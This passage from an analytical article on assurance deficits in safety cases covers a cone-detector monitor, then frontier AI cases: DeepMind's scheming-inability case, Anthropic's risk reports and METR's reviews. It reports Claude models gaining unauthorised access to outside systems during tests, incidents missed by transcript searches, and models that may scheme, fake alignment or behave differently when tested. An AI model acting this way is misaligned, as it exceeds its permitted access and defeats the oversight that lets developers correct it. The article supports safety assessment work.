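| Test result alone | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| At release, with the dataset deficit | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| After one clean window | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| After ten clean windows | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| After one more window, with five violations | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

Simply counting the last window would have lowered belief only to 0.94. Herd and colleagues chose the harsher rule because a violation calls for prompt action, while a period without violations is only weak evidence of safety. After such a drop, returning belief to 0.95 would take nearly 100 windows without a violation.

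The fall seems about right for a warning signal, but the rise is much too fast. At 30 frames a second, ten windows last just over three seconds. Three seconds of driving past cones in sunshine should not remove nine-tenths of the doubt about a dataset that may contain no rain. The 100 frames show nearly the same scene, so they are far from 100 separate observations. Herd and colleagues assume that the windows are independent, and plan to relax this assumption in later work. Until then, engineers could record a separate deficit for each condition, so that only night driving reduces the doubt about night. In one of the simulations, a short night-time drive left some uncertainty because the monitor had gathered too little evidence.

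The monitor also tolerates more missed detections than the claim does. Suppose every frame contains five cones and the detector always misses two. It never misses half the cones, so every window is clean and belief keeps rising, even though recall has fallen to 60%. A stricter threshold would help but would cause more false alarms.

A more basic difficulty is that the monitor needs the true number of cones. Herd and colleagues used a simulator that provides this number, but it is usually unavailable on a real road. Habli and colleagues point out that this makes an image classifier's performance hard to judge while it is running. Engineers can compare the camera with another sensor, check whether the incoming images still resemble the training data, or have people label a sample later. Each method has its own deficits. For example, two sensors may both miss a cone hidden behind a truck.

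#### Passing the doubt up the argument

A change in one claim should also affect the claims above it. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* proposes rules for propagating these changes, again using subjective logic. The rules require two opinions for every link in the argument, one on whether the conclusion holds if the premise is true and one on whether it holds if the premise is false. A confidence argument at an ACP could supply these opinions.

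In the paper's small example, a true premise gives 0.95 belief in the conclusion at each link and leaves 0.05 uncertain. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top goal reaches only 0.86, and all the remaining uncertainty comes from the links. Operational data can improve an item of evidence, but better recall figures will not show that detecting cones is enough to recognise a construction site, so that inference still needs an argument.

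Like Dempster's rule, the calculation assumes that the items it combines are independent. The paper acknowledges that this assumption often fails for learned components, where several metrics may come from the same dataset or model. For instance, if labellers overlooked cones, both the recall and a robustness score measured on the same images would be too high.

Operation can also reveal a doubt that nobody had recorded. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer and is now in clinical trials and clinical use. After deployment, its assessors recognised a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system can correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on the map it produces. A monitor that counted correct classifications would have recorded each such case as a success. The discovery led the assessors to return to the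 hazard analysis at stage 1.

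## Assurance deficits in frontier AI safety cases

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have no single task like finding traffic cones, so their developers can't simply count errors and compare the total with a limit. A safety case for a frontier model usually makes a broad claim, such as that deploying the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes three ways to argue for such a claim. The developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm (an inability argument), that it could but safeguards would stop it (a control argument), or that it could but people have reason to trust that it won't (a trustworthiness argument).

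An inability argument is attractive because the developer doesn't have to show what the model would do if it were more capable. But developers can't observe an inability, so they can only watch the model fail at test tasks, called evaluations, and infer that it would fail elsewhere too.

Suppose a model fails 50 independent attempts at a task. The developers can be 95% confident only that it succeeds less than about 6% of the time, and a model with a 6% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. More attempts would reduce this doubt, but they would not show whether the testers gave the model poor instructions or tools, whether the task is unlike the real activity, or whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. All these doubts are about the testing, so the two-layer method puts them in the confidence argument, and the safety case here depends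 mostly on that argument.

### Doubt in a cyber-misuse case

The 2025 study applies Assurance 2.0 to a published template for an inability case about cyber misuse. Assurance 2.0 records doubts as defeaters inside the main argument. The top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The first supporting claim is that, even without safeguards, the system would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting. The second is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

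The source of doubt depends on the kind of step. Dividing attacks into conventional and novel covers every attack in principle, but a borderline case may fall between the two definitions, as with the commanded and uncommanded insulin doses.

The inference from evaluation results to the real world is much less secure. The claim about conventional attacks covers "any realistic setting", but the evaluations cover only the settings that the testers built, so the safety case needs an argument that the difference doesn't matter. The test results are also weak evidence if a model capable of the harm would often have produced the same ones.

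The claim about novel attacks has a different problem. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the template supports it directly with evidence and no argument, so a reader cannot tell why the evidence should be enough. This claim is probably the harder of the two to support, because nobody can list attacks that do not exist yet.

#### Putting a number on it

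The study also tries to calculate confidence in a small fragment of the case with seven components. To be 95% confident in the fragment's overall claim, an evaluator needs to be 99.3% confident in each component. The result is almost the same whether the evaluator multiplies the probabilities or adds up the doubts. A case with 70 such components would need 99.93% confidence in each.

The researchers doubt that anyone could justify such figures, especially for judgements about the future. They also note that the calculation assumes independent components that must all be true, and that a case with several diverse arguments for the same claim might support more confidence. However, diverse arguments help only if they do not share a deficit, and several evaluations of one model by one team may well share several.

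A developer can also make a weaker claim that people can be more confident in. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a model poses no cyber risk, and 97% confident that the chance of harm above a stated size is at most 1% a year. Bloomfield and colleagues derived a worst-case limit on the chance of harm by treating harm as certain if the claim is false. That limit is 10% for the stronger claim and about 4% for the weaker one, so the weaker claim is more useful to decision-makers, although it sounds less reassuring.

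To obtain the individual probabilities, the researchers tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a figure separately and revise it after seeing one another's reasoning. They used language models instead of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect. The estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may agree with one another because they share the same blind spots.

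The study offers more practical help with deciding which defeaters to investigate first, based on how much each would lower confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much work it would take to resolve. Suppose one defeater has a 20% chance of proving justified, would lower confidence by 30 percentage points, and would take ten days to investigate. Another has a 50% chance, would lower confidence by 4 points, and would take one day. The expected loss of confidence is 6 points for the first and 2 for the second. Per day of work, that is 0.6 points for the first and 2 for the second, so a day spent on the second resolves more doubt. But the first could overturn the decision to deploy, so a team short of time should not leave it until last.

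The researchers conclude that numerical confidence is hard to justify but that trying to estimate it improves the safety case. Frontier AI has no equivalent of DO-178C or ISO 26262 to set how much assurance a given risk requires, so developers have to decide for themselves. The researchers recommend common guidelines and outside reviewers whose job is to find flaws. They also advise using pictures more than text to show confidence to executives. A picture may help an executive find the weakest branch of an argument, but a single figure such as 95% would hide which doubt accounts for the other 5%, even in a picture.

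### An outside review of a Google DeepMind case

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They argue that a model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth at the level of the best humans to do this, and that evaluations show Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

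*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six reviewers who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praise the case for being unusually open about its structure and some of its own possible defeaters. Their most serious doubts concern the premise that severe harm requires both abilities, rather than the test scores. They found that part of this premise was supported only by an intuitive analogy with human employees. As a counterexample, they cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which accidentally disrupted 8.5 million computers without any concealment.

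A hypothetical calculation shows how much the argument depends on the premise that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the evaluations are wrong about stealth and an independent 10% chance that they are wrong about situational awareness. The chance that they are wrong about both is 1%. If there is also an independent 10% chance that the premise is false, the chance that the argument fails rises to about 11%. Better evaluations could reduce that by only about one percentage point.

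Whether 11% would be tolerable depends on how critical the system is, which DeepMind's researchers do not analyse. They also do not define "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Their own rough assessment suggested high criticality, which would require much stronger evidence.

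The reviewers also fault the case for its unresolved defeaters. Under Assurance 2.0, mentioning a defeater is not enough to make it an acceptable residual risk. Hawkins and colleagues' patterns similarly require a reason for accepting a deficit.

Another gap concerns how long the case remains valid. The case relies on the model lacking situational awareness, but this ability makes a model more useful, so its developers are working to increase it. The reviewers want the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. That statement corresponds to the "reopen if" entry in the record for the missing loop analysis, and it is more urgent here because the developers are making the change deliberately.

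Two of the reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence formally. They found that this made them examine it more carefully, but that the results were not directly useful. The 2025 study found the same, but the two projects are not independent because Stephen Barrett led both.

The review is limited because the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, whose staff may have done some of the missing analysis without publishing it. The reviewers also did not know whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

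### Starting before the model exists

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York attribute such gaps to writing the safety case too late. Frontier AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests have found nothing wrong with it. In aerospace, by contrast, an engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing is one step among many.

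A team that discovers a deficit after training has fewer ways to address it. It can gather more evidence, restrict the model's use or add safeguards, but changing the model itself may mean repeating expensive work. Feakins and colleagues give the example of altering the training so that the model learns less about dangerous weapons. If a team considers this before training, the safety case can argue that the model is unlikely to have the knowledge, and evaluations can check that argument instead of being its only support.

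They also reject a suggestion in the frontier AI literature that arguments about a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They argue that the more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety may depend on the people around it. This seems right for at least some claims. For example, a safeguard that relies on staff to investigate alarms works only if they are willing to do so.

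Their broader objection is that frontier developers justify using safety cases by pointing to other industries, and that this justification fails if the developers adopt the name but none of the techniques. The objection is fair, but it would be stronger with better evidence that the techniques work in those industries. Existing trials do not provide that evidence for the separation of safety from confidence.

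The paper, from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, ends with a case study that starts from two hazardous events and works from a risk assessment towards a safety argument. In the first event, a model has capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but doesn't. Because the case study draws on theoretical sketches of safety cases, it can show how to organise an argument but not whether that argument would change a real decision.

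### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first one on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It sets out the level of risk but is not presented as a safety case. The reports are still structured arguments, and outsiders have reviewed them in more depth than most safety cases are reviewed in public.

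Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its assessment of catastrophic misalignment on eight claims. Most concern the models and their safeguards. For example, one claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely to pervade their behaviour. The seventh claim, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is about the analysts' work and plays the same role as the claim that a hazard list is complete. In the two-layer method, it would belong in the confidence argument.

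Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, but based it mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker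 than the public evidence suggested.

The table below restates these findings as assurance deficits for illustration. The list is not METR's own, and METR may not have suggested the remedies in the last column.

| Assertion | Knowledge gap | Reason for the doubt | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely | Whether the alignment tests would reveal it | METR found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment | Measure how often the tests detect misalignment that researchers have planted on purpose |
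| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm | How much the monitoring misses | Withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker | Let outside evaluators measure the proportion missed |
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | How long this will stay true | METR's agreement depends mainly on limited capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities might change suddenly with scale | Repeat the tests for each new model, and state which result would end the argument |
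| The overall risk is low | Whether the methods would show a higher risk if there were one | METR was not confident that they would | State in advance which findings would raise the rating |

The first two deficits are tolerable only while the third assertion holds. In the terms of Hawkins and colleagues' pattern, METR in effect accepted them because they barely changed its conclusion, since even a misaligned and poorly monitored model would probably not be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a 1% chance that it is capable enough, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the chance of catastrophe is fifty times as high, at 2.5%. This is why a reader should not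 carry the "low" rating over to the next model.

Anthropic and METR reached the same conclusion by giving weight to different claims, which a reader who saw only the rating would miss. An overall confidence argument would be the natural place to record which claims the conclusion depends on.

The August report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This review may catch errors of reasoning, but it cannot count as independent support, since a misaligned Claude might write a misleading review.

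#### A gap in the search for incidents

Anthropic's investigation of the cybersecurity incidents shows how a deficit of this kind can hide counter-evidence. In July the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that also involved internet access. Staff came across this set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

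Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that a preliminary scan had flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. The result is reassuring, but four detections are weak evidence of how many incidents the search would miss. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the designers of Anthropic's search already knew what the four looked like.

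The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) had agreed that the risk of sabotage by that model was very low, partly because people had used it for weeks without major incidents, although METR considered several of the supporting claims weak. The January incident does not refute that judgement, because it happened in a test without the usual cyber safeguards, but it does show that the absence of known incidents depends on how thoroughly people have looked for them.

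#### Agreement without adequate reasons

METR had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's February report, where Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the staff survey behind the argument was too small, had answer options that were too coarse, and provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

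Such a verdict matters even though the rating stays the same. A safety case is supposed to let a reader reach the conclusion from the evidence in it. If the reader needs better evidence from elsewhere, the case has failed to do this, even though its conclusion may be true. The method would also be no better at detecting danger next time.

#### Who can see the evidence

The withheld examples make it necessary to ask whose knowledge has the gap, which the early papers on deficits did not have to consider. Anthropic's staff knew about the examples and METR learned of them, but the public did not. Public readers therefore had a larger deficit in their knowledge of how strong the monitoring was than the published report suggested, and they could not have determined its size from the public evidence.

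METR's access was limited too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate reply, and as of early December 2026 the August report seems to be its latest. But five days before the review came out, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, because it could not publish everything relevant to safety.

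The first results, on the automation of AI research, appeared in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had reported in August that they had not, though it said it was less confident than before. Wider access therefore cast doubt on Anthropic's claim about the threshold, but not on the conclusion that risk was low.

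Readers outside the company gained less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table is useful for any confidence argument with secret evidence, because it at least shows readers where they are relying on somebody else's judgement.

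Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. Other scientists could then check the evaluators' reasoning as well as the company's. Her argument counts against treating a structured safety case as the main goal at this stage, but less against keeping a list of deficits, which investigators could use to decide what evidence to look for.

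### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

Even a complete list of deficits is of little use if the person who approves a release does not understand it. The August report runs to 186 pages, and developers can now have AI systems write much of such a document. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case used to show that its authors understood the system, but that time pressure and AI-generated text have made it a less reliable sign of understanding.

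Under one proposal, the decision-maker writes a Personal Understanding Statement, a small assurance case for the claim that he or she understands enough to make the decision. It covers the decision, how people have framed it, the system in its surroundings, and the safety justification. For each of these, the decision-maker must show that he or she can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. An executive might have to predict how the safety case for a model would change if the model's monitoring turned out to miss twice as much as expected.

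The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether it matters. This resembles a list of assurance deficits, except that someone in the company may already have the missing knowledge. For example, an engineer may know how often the monitoring fails when the executive doesn't. A conversation, rather than further testing, would close that gap. But the list depends on candour, and an executive who wants to release a model has a reason to keep it short.

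Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that makes robots to work beside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their software. They used DeepMind's scheming case as part of the company's safety case. Working through the method led them to change the system, the decision and the justification, which suggests that it does more than document what people already think. They also found that customers would benefit from safety cases for the models they buy, which frontier developers do not currently supply. However, the researchers played the roles themselves. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.
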